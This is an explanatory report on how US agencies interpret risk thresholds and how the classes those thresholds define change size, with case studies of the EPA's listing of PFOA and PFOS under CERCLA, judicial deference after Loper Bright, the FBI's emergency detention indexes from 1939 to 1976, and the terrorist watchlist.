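# How agencies interpret legal risk thresholds, and how the classes they define grow or shrink

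## What a risk threshold is and who decides what it means

A risk threshold is the test in a law or government order for deciding which people or products are dangerous enough to need special treatment. Such thresholds determine whose names go on the US terrorist watchlist, which drugs fall under the tightest controls, which computer chips need an export license and which artificial intelligence (AI) models are subject to extra safety requirements. Legislators or a president usually write the test, and agency officials then decide what it means for each person, chemical or machine.

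A risk tier is a class defined by a threshold, with particular duties or restrictions for whoever or whatever crosses it. Its governing text is the statute, executive order or directive that creates it. The operating agency is the body that applies the text case by case and keeps the list of what is in the tier. The listed class is whoever or whatever is in the tier at a given time.

The US Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or Superfund), which Congress passed in 1980, has all of these parts. It makes polluters pay for cleaning up hazardous substances. Many substances are covered automatically because other environmental laws list them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can add any other substance that, on release, "may present substantial danger" to public health, welfare or the environment. The list has more than 800 substances, according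 to Leopold, Phillips and colleagues (2026) in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Designation of PFOA and PFOS*.

An agency has to interpret those four words before it can apply them. In April 2024 EPA applied them to PFOA and PFOS, two compounds from a chemical family that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in cookware, rain-repellent clothing and firefighting foam. EPA first took "may" to mean that a possibility of harm is enough. According to Dennen's *D.C. Circuit Applies 'Loper Bright' and Uses Textual Interpretation* (2026), it then weighed the harm that exposure can do and how the substance moves, persists and changes in the environment. This working meaning is the agency's reading of the threshold, while a designation is its decision to put a named substance in the tier. The two designations expanded the list without any change to the phrase Congress wrote, and according to Kelley Drye's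 *PFOA and PFOS Are Upheld as CERCLA Hazardous Substances* (2026), they were the first new ones since 1980.

### Three kinds of threshold

Some thresholds are numbers. The Durbin Amendment, a 2010 provision on the fees banks collect when customers pay by debit card, applies to banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Somebody still has to decide which assets count, on what date, and whether to include those of a parent company. The number is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. The European Union's threshold for the most capable AI models, 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a unit of computation) used in training, is a proxy for what a model can do.

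Other thresholds are legal standards, phrases that call for judgment, so two careful officials with the same file can reach different conclusions. Examples are "may present substantial danger" and the "reasonable suspicion" required to place a person on the terrorist watchlist.

A threshold can also be a comparison with existing members of a class. In the United States, a manufacturer can bring many medical devices to market by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Each new device can then become the point of comparison for the next, so the standard can shift slightly each time.

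Laws and regulations often combine legal standards with numerical thresholds. Under CERCLA, a legal standard determines which substances EPA may add to the list of hazardous substances, and a number determines which spills people must report. For PFOA and PFOS, they must report any spill of more than one pound within a 24-hour period.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists treat the choice between a number and a phrase as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing: lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a judge or official gives a standard its content afterward, when looking at what somebody did.

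A rule takes more work to draft than a standard, because the drafter has to decide in advance how it applies to cases that have not yet come up, but that work is done only once. A standard is easier to draft, but every regulated person then has to guess what it means, and every official has to work it out afresh. Rules therefore tend to take less work overall when there are many similar cases, and standards when cases are few and unlike one another. Rules also lead to errors that standards can avoid. They cover some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones, because a line that anyone can check in advance rarely matches the danger exactly.

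Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, warns against equating rules with simplicity, because how finely a law distinguishes between cases is separate from when its detail is decided. An agency can write an intricate rule or apply a standard crudely.

Agencies often turn a standard into a rule because it is more convenient for everyone, but they can get the rule wrong. The Durbin Amendment requires debit card fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to a bank's costs. In 2011 the Federal Reserve converted that phrase into a cap of 21 cents per transaction plus 0.05% of the transaction's value. On October 26, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that threw out the cap because of the costs the agency had counted in setting it. Congress had told the Federal Reserve to count the incremental cost of a particular transaction and to ignore costs not specific to it. *Eighth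 Circuit Invalidates Federal Reserve’s 21-Cent Debit Card Interchange Fee Cap* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the cap included some fixed costs without properly separating the two kinds of cost.

### Where agencies fix a reading

Agencies interpret risk thresholds most visibly in regulations. A US agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a binding text, which must be a foreseeable development of the draft. The process is slow and leaves a long written record.

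Public guidance is quicker. An agency uses it to tell the people it regulates how it understands a threshold, generally without binding anyone, and can replace it when its views change. Agencies also write internal manuals for the staff who do the listing. Outsiders may never see these manuals, particularly where the list concerns national security, but a sentence in one about what counts as enough evidence can affect the size of a list more than anything in the statute.

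Individual listing decisions also shape what a threshold means. An examiner or tribunal rules on one case, later officials follow the example, and over some hundreds of cases they develop a working meaning that nobody ever wrote down. Someone who compared only the statute and the regulations from one decade to the next would miss it.

### How US courts check a reading

For forty years, American judges gave agencies considerable latitude in interpreting statutes. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over EPA's reading of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act, the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If it had, the court followed Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even one the judges would not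 have chosen. The test rested on a presumption that Congress, by leaving a statute ambiguous, had meant to leave the choice to the agency.

Under *Chevron*, courts deferred to agency interpretations issued as regulations or formal orders, but mostly not to those in opinion letters or informal orders. According to Stephenson (2026) in *The Gray Area*, the reasoning was that Congress would hardly have wanted agencies to make binding law through such informal means.

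The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the presumption in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which the reviewing court decides "all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency has reasoned carefully and held the view consistently, and earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law. But sometimes the best reading is that Congress gave the agency discretion, whether by expressly letting it define a term, by leaving it to fill in details, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then checks only that the agency stayed within that discretion and gave reasons for its decision.

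The width of that exception matters because many risk thresholds are flexible phrases. Matthew Stephenson, a law professor at Harvard, argues that it should cover most of the everyday work of listing. He draws on two Supreme Court cases. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), the Court accepted an agency's conclusion that a railroad with arrangements at several coal mines was not a "producer" of coal, but decided for itself whether coal could change hands under the statute without a transfer of title. In *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), the Court first determined for itself that "employee" did not carry its traditional common-law meaning, and only then deferred to the labor board's finding that newspaper sellers were employees.

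Stephenson derives a presumption from these. Under this presumption, when a statute empowers an agency to decide which cases belong in a category with unclear boundaries, the agency draws the line and courts ask only whether it did so reasonably. Judges still decide questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a word has its ordinary or technical sense, or whether the agency must consider a certain factor at all. The agency decides how much weight to give a factor. *Chevron* had covered both kinds of question, so this version is much narrower.

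But the Court played down the same two cases in *Loper Bright*. It said that they applied only to fact-bound determinations and that it had often failed to follow them, citing a 1944 decision in which it refused to defer on whether a warehouse was a "public utility". Stephenson replies that the Court exaggerated the inconsistency, and that even a patchy history would not make the doctrine unlawful or unwise today.

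The Supreme Court came close to the question in March 2026. *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* concerned a family from El Salvador who sought asylum after death threats and an assault. The immigration judge had believed their testimony, so the dispute was over whether those facts amounted to "persecution". Dallas explains in *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute* that all nine justices held that appeals courts must accept the immigration board's answer unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to conclude otherwise. Stephenson favors the same allocation, but the justices based it on the wording and history of the immigration statute. They stated in a footnote (reproduced in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question*, 2026) that they therefore did not need to address the argument from *Loper Bright*, so the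 broader presumption is still only a proposal.

Uneven deference can also shrink a class. In *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Sarah Paoletti points out that the immigration board reviews a judge's legal conclusions afresh when the judge has granted protection, while the government asks the federal courts to defer when the board has refused it. If that pattern holds, grants get closer scrutiny than refusals, and fewer people qualify under the same statutory words.

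In August 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on a challenge to EPA's two designations. Seven industry groups had argued that "may present substantial danger" required proof that harm *will* follow a release. The court interpreted the phrase without deferring to EPA, but agreed with the agency that a possibility of harm is enough if the danger is serious and real. Dennen notes that the judges repeatedly deferred to EPA's technical evaluations of cost estimates and health studies. This is roughly the division Stephenson recommends, in which the court decides whether the law requires "may" or "will" and the agency weighs the evidence. The judges did not need a new presumption to divide the decisions this way, because courts already largely defer to technical judgments when they review whether an agency acted arbitrarily.

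It is hard to say how much has changed in practice. In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reviewed 91 decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* and found that agencies' readings prevailed in 57% of them, compared with 70% or more in studies of the *Chevron* years. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases where the court found that Congress had delegated discretion, but only 4 of the 19 where it found the words unambiguous. A Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* called the win rates "pretty consistent" with the past. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the doctrine. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published cases, cautions that many factors complicate such inferences. One is probably that agencies and their opponents choose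 different disputes to litigate once the rules change. The 16 wins out of 18 may also be partly circular, because a judge inclined to uphold an agency's reading can do so by finding a delegation.

Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance, and it has treated the novelty of a claim as a warning sign. Mendelson, in *Tossing Sand in the Regulatory Gears*, sees this as part of a wider judicial hostility to agencies that change course. An agency that extends an old threshold to a new technology is in a weaker legal position than one that leaves the technology out.

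### Scope drift and policy drift

Scope drift is a change in who or what is on a list without a change in the governing text that required it. The term does not imply wrongdoing. EPA's two designations fit the definition, and a court found them lawful.

A listed class can change size for five reasons. The first is a change in the text, as when a legislature lowers a number or adds a category. This kind of change is not drift.

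The second is a change in interpretation. *Feds Say End Of Chevron Deference Justifies ESA 'Harm' Rule* (Mehta 2026) reports that in October 2026 government lawyers were defending a new definition of "harm" under the Endangered Species Act before federal judges in California and South Carolina. Such reversals may be less common than their publicity suggests. The law professors Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack gathered the regulations that the D.C. appeals court had upheld as permissible readings of ambiguous statutes between 2004 and 2024, and found that agencies rarely reversed them (Vanderbilt Law School, *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*). But these regulations had already survived a lawsuit, so their stability doesn't show how often agencies change their interpretations in guidance or manuals.

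Third, the pool of persons or products that could come up for listing can change. Chemists synthesize new drugs and engineers build faster chips. New evidence can also make an old product a candidate, as happened with compounds that had been in use since the 1940s.

Fourth, removal can slow down or speed up. If one official can add a name but removing it requires a review that nobody has time to do, the list grows even when the rate of additions stays the same. Fifth, the unit of counting can change. EPA's designation covers PFOA and PFOS together with their salts and structural isomers, so the same decision added two entries but a much larger number of chemicals. Several of these causes usually operate at once, and separating their effects requires some calculation.

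Political scientists have an older and narrower idea called policy drift, in which a rule stays fixed but its effect changes because the world around it does. Jacob Hacker brought the idea into wide use in the 2000s with his work on the American welfare state. The standard example is a minimum wage that legislators leave alone while prices rise, so that it buys less every year. Drift can be deliberate, since people who like the result need only block an update.

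Numerical thresholds are especially likely to become outdated. Congress did not tie the Durbin Amendment's $10 billion threshold to inflation, so banks can cross it just because prices and balance sheets grow. A legal standard is easier to keep current because the agency can adjust its reading as circumstances change. In a 2007 passage that Mendelson quotes, the Supreme Court similarly explained that the Clean Air Act's wording is broad because, without flexibility, new circumstances and new science would soon have made the act obsolete. But that flexibility also lets an agency enlarge or shrink a class without going back to Congress.

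## The FBI's lists of people to detain in an emergency, 1939 to the 1970s

In November 1939, two months after war broke out in Europe, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began a list of people to arrest if the United States went to war. No statute created the list, so the FBI both set the threshold and interpreted it. Congress first set a legal standard in 1950, but the FBI and its parent, the Justice Department, kept using their own. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), which Senate investigators compiled largely from FBI and Justice Department records, traces the list over more than thirty years and several changes of name.

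### The first list

The original threshold was whether a person's "presence at liberty" during a war or national emergency would be a menace to public peace and safety. Agents looked for people with strong Nazi or Communist "tendencies", and supervisors at headquarters divided the names into two classes. Class 1 was for people to arrest and intern as soon as the United States went to war with the government they served or supported. Class 2 was for people whose past activities showed "the possibility but not the probability" that they would act against the country's interests. Agents were only to watch them, so at first the possibility of harm was not grounds for arrest.

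Agents gathered names from newspaper archives, school and employment records, and confidential sources. If asked, they were to say they were checking compliance with a law requiring foreign agents to register. By June 1940 the FBI was calling the result a custodial detention list. It was investigating every member of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization, along with Communists who ran for office, wrote books or attended meetings where speakers preached revolution. The FBI used membership and political activity as proxies for danger, and agents could document both without evidence that a person was planning a crime.

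That June the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, asked Attorney General Robert Jackson for guidance on the list. Jackson assigned a new Justice Department unit to review the names. Hoover objected that sharing the files would expose informants, but after five months of negotiation the FBI had to hand the files over. Lawyers outside the FBI could therefore check its judgments from 1941 to 1943.

The department's plans treated foreigners and citizens differently. Existing law allowed the government to intern citizens of an enemy country. A committee would consider prosecuting listed Americans, for example under the Smith Act of 1940, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the department used the program only against enemy aliens and interned several thousand of them. These internments were separate from the detention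 of 112,000 Japanese and Japanese Americans in 1942, which the FBI had opposed.

### Biddle's order and the Security Index

In July 1943 Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, ordered an end to the list. He wrote that no statute authorized a detention list of citizens and that the classification was "inherently unreliable". He considered the evidence inadequate and the standards defective, and he rejected the idea that anyone could judge how dangerous a person was without considering the time, the environment and other circumstances. Better evidence and a tighter standard might have answered his first two criticisms of the classification, but not the third.

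Hoover kept the list and renamed it the Security Index. It now covered people "who may be dangerous or potentially dangerous" to public safety or internal security. He told agents never to mention it in their reports or discuss it with anyone outside the FBI except army and navy intelligence. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which reviewed federal programs for Congress, found no evidence in its audit *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1976) that the FBI told the Attorney General about the index. In March 1946 Hoover informed a new Attorney General, Tom Clark, about it but did not say that it had existed since Biddle's order.

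The index had meanwhile narrowed and begun to widen again. In 1944 headquarters told field offices to investigate only "key figures" among the Communists. Many offices kept opening cases based on membership alone, so a year later headquarters repeated the instruction, and agents prepared cards only for the most important people in the movement. In February 1946 the head of the FBI's Intelligence Division recommended going back to cards for every party member. He reasoned that in a war with the Soviet Union any Communist working in industry could do damage. Hoover told Clark that the FBI was taking steps to list all party members and anyone else who would be dangerous in such a crisis.

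By September 1949, when the Justice Department asked for the criteria, the FBI had a two-part test for listing someone. First, the person had to be a member or affiliate of the Communist Party, a similar group or the Nationalist Party of Puerto Rico, or have acted in a way that showed sympathy with one of them. Second, there had to be a further fact, such as training in the organization, a potential for espionage or sabotage, or a job in an industry vital to defense, health or welfare. A party member who worked at a power station could therefore be listed without having done anything illegal.

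### The Emergency Detention Act

Hoover had repeatedly asked for a law to support the detention plans. The Justice Department preferred to rely on the president suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. According to an internal memorandum from the late 1940s, asking Congress for legislation would only start "a loud and acrimonious discussion". Congress passed the Emergency Detention Act anyway in September 1950, over President Harry Truman's veto, as part of a larger internal security law.

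The act was narrower than the FBI's criteria. In an emergency, the government could detain a person if there was "reasonable ground to believe that such person probably will engage in" espionage or sabotage, or conspire with others to do so. The detained person would get a hearing, then review by an administrative board and an appeal to a federal court. The FBI listed people it considered potentially dangerous, mostly because of their political associations. In 1939 it had distinguished between possibility and probability much as the act did, but by 1950 a possibility was enough to put a person on the arrest list.

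According to an FBI memorandum that the Church Committee obtained, Attorney General J. Howard McGrath told Hoover to disregard the act and proceed with the existing program. Department officials recognized that the program conflicted with the act, but called the act unworkable. The act required individual warrants, while the department's plan used a single master warrant for everyone on the list. The department also said that it did not have the staff to review the names, so in an emergency agents should arrest everyone on the index, "thus resolving any possible doubtful cases in favor of the Government".

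In 1951 FBI officials pressed for a review of each name, partly to avoid an accusation of "Police State tactics". The department agreed and drafted criteria closer to the act, but the FBI complained that these would exclude people it considered dangerous. Some had been on the index for years without any recent sign of subversive activity. The FBI wanted to keep them unless there was positive evidence that they had broken with the movement. It did not count inactivity as such evidence, because the Communist Party was known to use "sleepers", members who stayed inactive until needed.

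The dispute lasted more than a year. In 1952 an FBI official wrote that the index, which then held 19,577 names, included "many persons whom we consider dangerous but who do not fall within" the act's standards. Attorney General James McGranery nevertheless approved the FBI's criteria. Officials knew that the act excluded some of the people on the list and kept them there, which went well beyond reading a vague phrase generously. Courts had no chance to object because the investigations were secret and did not lead to prosecutions.

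### Growth, cuts and the cancelled cards

The Security Index more than doubled in under five years and then lost about half its names in one.

| Date | Names on the Security Index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 1950 | 11,930 | Church Committee |
| January 1951 | 13,901 | GAO |
| May 1951 | 15,390 | Church Committee |
| 1952 | 19,577 | Church Committee |
| End of 1954 | 26,174 | Church Committee |
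| October 1955 | about 12,900 | GAO |
| Mid-1958 | 12,870 | Church Committee |
| Mid-1959 | 11,982 | Church Committee |
| February 1969 | about 10,200 | GAO |

About 97% of the people on the index in July 1950 were US citizens, whom the government could not intern under the law on enemy aliens. The two sources explain the first increase differently. GAO presents the 13,901 names as a result of the Emergency Detention Act, while the Church Committee attributes them to the FBI's decision, after the Korean War began, to include all active members of the Communist Party. The Church Committee's explanation, which would make the increase an example of scope drift, is more convincing because the FBI did not change its criteria to match the act.

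When the index peaked at 26,174 names, the FBI had marked 11,033 people for priority arrest, including party leaders and Communists it thought capable of sabotage. Officials decided to halve this group so that agents could make the arrests more efficiently. Early in 1955 the FBI also tightened the criteria for the whole index, mainly because Justice Department lawyers were not reviewing every case and FBI officials expected criticism for judging their own investigations. No new statute required the change, and the revised criteria still differed from those in the act.

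Field offices kept the cancelled cards because the FBI still regarded the people listed on them as "potential threats" whose cases it might want to reconsider in an all-out emergency. Agents would destroy a card only if the person became an informant or otherwise showed a complete break with subversive groups.

In 1956 the FBI made the cancelled cards the basis of a revised Communist Index. It had kept an index of that name since 1948 for people who did not meet the Security Index criteria, and the older version had become unwieldy. In early 1951 the New York office alone had 42,000 names on it, compared with 2,897 on the Security Index. At the same ratio nationwide, the Communist Index would have held more than 200,000 names.

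The revised Communist Index had 17,783 names by 1958. It and the Security Index together had about 30,650, more than the Security Index alone had at its peak. The combined total may still have fallen since 1954, but there is no reliable figure for the older Communist Index in that year. The decline in the Security Index alone therefore overstates how many people the FBI had stopped tracking. After a review in 1959, the FBI reduced the Communist Index to 12,784 names by the Church Committee's count, or 13,015 by GAO's. People on the Communist Index were at less risk than those on the Security Index because the detention plans did not provide for their arrest.

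In 1960 the FBI renamed it the Reserve Index and split it in two. Section A was for people who did not qualify for the Security Index but might influence others or give money to subversive groups in an emergency. It covered teachers, writers, journalists, lawyers, doctors, scientists and union organizers. FBI officials suggested as examples the novelist Norman Mailer and a history teacher who lost his job after praising the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in class. Section B contained everyone else on the index, and membership in the Nation of Islam, a Black religious and political organization, became one of the grounds for inclusion. The FBI never told the Justice Department about the index under either name.

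### Resolving doubt in favor of investigation

The FBI's manual advised agents that no "hard-and-fast standards" could measure how dangerous a member of a revolutionary organization was. If it was unclear whether someone might be a current threat, "the question should be resolved in the interest of security and investigation conducted". An anonymous allegation could start a case if it was specific and serious enough.

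This rule governed investigations rather than the Security Index itself, but the FBI put people on the Index only after investigating them, so the rule increased the number of people it could list. Agents needed approval from headquarters before investigating students, faculty members or government officials. By 1960 headquarters had opened about 432,000 files on individuals and groups in its work on subversion.

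The FBI also counted silence against people. After the 1955 revision, agents often interviewed a person before deciding whether to list them, and could treat a refusal to cooperate as one sign of danger. GAO found that by 1970 the manual went further, requiring agents to list any witness who invoked the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination when an official body asked directly about membership in a subversive organization.

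### From the New Left to the Administrative Index

Party membership became a less useful proxy in the late 1960s. The FBI was now worried about the New Left, a loose movement of student radicals and opponents of the Vietnam War. Many of them belonged to no revolutionary organization, so agents were leaving them off the Security Index. In 1968 headquarters told agents that people's public statements and activities could be enough to list them if they showed "anarchistic tendencies" and a potential threat to security, although lawful dissent was not supposed to qualify.

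In September 1968 the Justice Department approved new criteria for the index and formally gave up its policy of ignoring the 1950 act. Anyone detained in an emergency would now get a hearing under the act's standard. The criteria for the index could remain looser than that standard, because department lawyers thought the FBI needed flexibility to keep people under surveillance. The new criteria set time limits on old evidence, such as five years for membership in a revolutionary organization and three for leadership of an affiliated group. But a final criterion allowed the FBI to list somebody who met none of the others if the facts "clearly and unmistakably" showed the person was dangerous.

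Parts of the list went out of date despite the time limits. In February 1969 the FBI suspended most investigations of people in the two lower-priority groups on the index. By the fall of 1970 these groups contained about 10,690 people, and the FBI had done almost no work on 6,924 of them since the suspension. Many had moved or changed jobs, and agents no longer knew where they were.

Congress repealed the Emergency Detention Act in 1971, which removed the statutory basis for the Security Index. FBI officials began looking for a way to keep the index, arguing that in an attack the president could ask Congress for new detention powers and would need a list immediately. In October, Attorney General John Mitchell advised that the repeal did not prevent the FBI from keeping an index for administrative purposes. The FBI then replaced the Security Index with the Administrative Index, or ADEX.

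The Justice Department no longer reviewed the names. FBI officials saw this as an advantage, because department lawyers had "frequently removed" people who, on a strict legal interpretation, should not have been candidates for arrest. Since the new index was officially not a detention list, the FBI could choose people by their "overall potential" for harmful acts. The lowest of its four categories covered the kind of people who had been on the Reserve Index, including teachers, writers and lawyers whose influence worried the FBI.

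The FBI's list was larger after Congress repealed the act, with about 13,000 names in ADEX in January 1972. Some of the increase came from combining two indexes rather than from finding more dangerous people. One FBI official later acknowledged that others could interpret ADEX "as a means to circumvent repeal".

Hoover died in May 1972, and the FBI soon narrowed the list again. Officials wanted to keep only people who were "an actual danger now", and they worried about how the existing criteria would look to congressional committees. They expected the change to remove two-thirds of the names. According to GAO, the revised criteria excluded people who were merely members of a subversive organization, and headquarters reviewed the list every 90 days.

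Some people were still hard to remove from the index, and they did not know they were on it. In September 1973 a field office recommended removing a 63-year-old woman who sat on a group's main committee, because nothing in her past or present activities suggested a danger to national security. Headquarters refused, citing her previous leadership positions and the lack of any sign that her activities had changed. The index was down to 1,250 names by November 1975, and the FBI ended it on January 14, 1976.

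The FBI made its largest cuts to the lists, in 1955 and after 1972, without an order from Congress or a court. The government never carried out its plans to detain American citizens from these lists, but being listed could still affect people. The FBI regularly sent information about people on the Security Index to the Secret Service. It also gave the passport office the names in the highest-priority group so that the FBI could learn when they traveled abroad. In the late 1960s, it used the index to choose targets for COINTELPRO, its covert program to disrupt political groups and discredit their members.

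### The audits of 1976 and 1977

The 1976 audit examined the investigations behind these lists. GAO took a random sample of 898 cases from the 19,659 that ten FBI field offices had worked on in 1974. Of these, 797 were about individuals, and the FBI routinely considered the subjects of such investigations for ADEX. The Attorney General denied the auditors proper access to the investigative files, so they worked from summaries that FBI agents prepared.

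The auditors graded the evidence on which the FBI had opened each case as hard, medium or soft, and compared it with what the investigation found. When the FBI started with hard evidence, it found that the person was a leader, a member or prone to violence in 81% of cases. The figure was 49% for medium evidence and 12% for soft evidence. About 36% of the cases had begun with soft evidence, and in 86% of those the FBI found no association with a group or its activities. A policy of investigating when in doubt therefore led the FBI to investigate many people it could not connect to the groups. Even the 81% figure overstates how well the FBI identified dangerous people, because it includes ordinary members.

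From the sample, GAO estimated that about 1.3% of the 17,528 cases on individuals led to a conviction and 2.7% gave the FBI advance knowledge of planned activities. The auditors cautioned that an operation meant to prevent violence might succeed by discouraging people from attempting it, which the case files would not show.

New guidelines from the Attorney General, which took effect on April 5, 1976, directed domestic intelligence investigations at people and groups whose actions, not only their words, showed a credible threat of illegal force or violence. They also separated preliminary from full investigations and required field offices to report regularly to headquarters and the Justice Department. Keller (1977), in *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations*, reported GAO's follow-up audit of 319 cases, selected at random from 2,431 matters that five field offices handled between April and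 November 1976.

The FBI's caseload fell by 93%, from 9,814 pending matters in June 1975 to 642 in June 1977. The FBI investigated 157 organizations in 1974, but by October 1977 it had 17 organizations and about 130 individuals under full investigation. It assigned an estimated 788 agents to the work in March 1975 and 143 in July 1977.

The guidelines were only one of the causes. Protest groups had become less militant, and Congress and others were investigating the FBI. In August 1975, eight months before the guidelines, the FBI began to favor "quality over quantity" in choosing cases. A year later it adopted a policy stricter than the guidelines. It also moved some investigations to other programs, which lowered the count without necessarily ending the cases. Keller concluded that the guidelines and the Justice Department's oversight had played a vital part, but nobody could measure their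 share exactly.

Their effect on supervision is easier to see. In the first audit, 73% of preliminary investigations had run past the 90-day limit, and headquarters did not know about roughly 65% of those. In the second, field offices had reported all but 7 of 58 preliminary investigations to headquarters, and they had closed five of those seven shortly after opening them.

The smaller caseload still produced few visible results. Only 10 of the 319 cases gave advance information about planned violence, helped to solve related crimes or led agents to items apparently intended for criminal use. Keller also warned that the new limits might not last, because officials could change or reinterpret guidelines that Congress had not written into law. By November 1977 the Justice Department unit responsible for policy guidance on these investigations had no staff.

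## The US terrorist watchlist

The FBI gave up its last index of supposedly dangerous Americans in 1976. Since 2003 it has run a far larger list, the US terrorist watchlist, which names people whom the government knows or suspects to be involved in terrorism. More than 99% of the entries are for people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. President George W. Bush, not Congress, set the threshold for listing in a directive, and officials from a group of security agencies have since interpreted it in guidance that they mostly keep secret.

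People on the list may be unable to board a plane, or may face long searches at airports and borders. Local police use it too. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) describes how officers check names against it during traffic stops and then receive instructions on how to handle a possible match. (GAO has been called the Government Accountability Office since 2004.)

### From "appropriately suspected" to reasonable suspicion

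Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, several agencies kept their own lists and often did not share them. The Federal Aviation Administration had 12 people on its no-fly list and did not know about a separate list at the State Department, according to *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a December 2023 staff report from the Senate Homeland Security Committee. In *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-6*, Bush (2003) ordered agencies to combine their information on people "known or appropriately suspected" to be engaged in terrorism, or in conduct that prepares for it, aids it or is related to it. The Attorney General then created the Terrorist Screening Center, a joint body that the FBI administers, to keep a single list.

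"Appropriately suspected" is not a standard legal term. It could have required enough evidence for an arrest, or only an official's hunch. By the end of 2009 the agencies had settled on reasonable suspicion, a standard between the two that comes from the law on police stops. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court let officers stop and frisk a person on less evidence than an arrest requires, as long as they could point to specific facts and reasonable inferences from them. Unlike a street stop, which usually lasts minutes and is obvious to the person stopped, a watchlist entry can last for years without the person ever finding out.

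The fullest public account of the test for listing someone is the *2013 Watchlist Guidance* (2014), a leaked copy of the edition that the agencies adopted in March 2013. An official must start from information he or she can put into words, consider all of it together, and may add rational inferences based on experience. This must provide an objective reason to believe that the person is a known or suspected terrorist. A guess is not enough, but the official does not need irrefutable evidence. An uncorroborated tip or a social media post can be enough if the official finds the source credible and the information specific.

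Officials may not list someone solely because of race, ethnicity, national origin, religion or activity that the First Amendment protects, but they may consider these factors alongside other evidence.

The label "known terrorist" includes anyone the United States or a foreign government has arrested for or charged with a terrorism-related crime, even without a conviction. Officials can keep a person on the watchlist even after an acquittal if they think the evidence still supports a reasonable suspicion.

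The agencies also had to define terrorism. No single definition in federal law suited them, so they combined parts of the criminal code, immigration law and a 2001 executive order on terrorist financing. Their definition covers acts that are violent or dangerous to "human life, property, or infrastructure" and that appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government. It also covers support such as money, transport or a safe house. The criminal code's definition of domestic terrorism requires a danger to human life, so adding property and infrastructure extended the agencies' definition to some conduct that the code leaves out.

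Some people are on the list under "exception records", which don't require meeting the test. These records can cover relatives and associates of suspected terrorists, and people who endorse or incite terrorism but whose exact role is unknown. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, officials use them mainly to decide which foreigners may enter the country. That use has some legal basis, because immigration law bars the spouses and children of certain terrorists. But GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) notes that US citizens with such a record may also lose access to faster airport screening. The exceptions seem further than anything else in the guidance from the text that Bush signed, because the words "known or appropriately suspected" are hard to apply to a person whose only connection is a suspected relative.

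### How a name reaches the list

Someone at an embassy, an intelligence service or a law enforcement agency first nominates a person to the watchlist. Nominations with an international connection go to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE). Analysts there send the names that qualify to the Terrorist Screening Center. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database* (2016), the FBI sends purely domestic cases straight to the screening center, so the counterterrorism center does not review them.

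Staff at the screening center then check that the nomination meets the reasonable-suspicion test and that the file has enough information to identify the person. In 2016 the minimum was a last name and one other detail, such as a first name or a date of birth. That is little information for an airline or a police officer who has to tell two people apart.

From fiscal year 2009 to 2013, the screening center rejected only 14,183 of 1,558,710 nominations, or 0.9%. Nominators may have known the standard well, or reviewers may have rarely questioned them. However, the rate covers more than new names, because a "nomination" can be any proposed change to a record, including a deletion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024). The list held only about 800,000 people in 2014, so many of the nominations probably concerned people already on it.

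Airlines and airport screeners work from smaller lists with stricter criteria. The government disclosed its criteria for the No Fly List during a lawsuit. A person must pose a threat of

- terrorism involving an aircraft,
- domestic terrorism against the US homeland,
- international terrorism against US government facilities or personnel abroad, or
- any violent act of terrorism that he or she is operationally capable of carrying out.

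A person on the Selectee List can fly after extra screening, and a federal air marshal may be on the flight. The criteria for this list are secret. In 2014 about 64,000 people, or 8% of the watchlist, were on the No Fly List and about 24,000 were on the Selectee List. A third list, the Expanded Selectee List, covers everyone else on the watchlist whose record has a full name and a date of birth, with no added criteria about danger. The government therefore applies a lower threshold for searching these people at airports than for banning them from flying.

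### The failed bombing of December 2009

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up a Northwest Airlines flight to Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria the month before. Officials had put Abdulmutallab in TIDE but not on the watchlist. The Senate Homeland Security Committee concluded that the government already had enough information to list him, which suggests that the main problem was how officials applied the standard rather than the standard itself.

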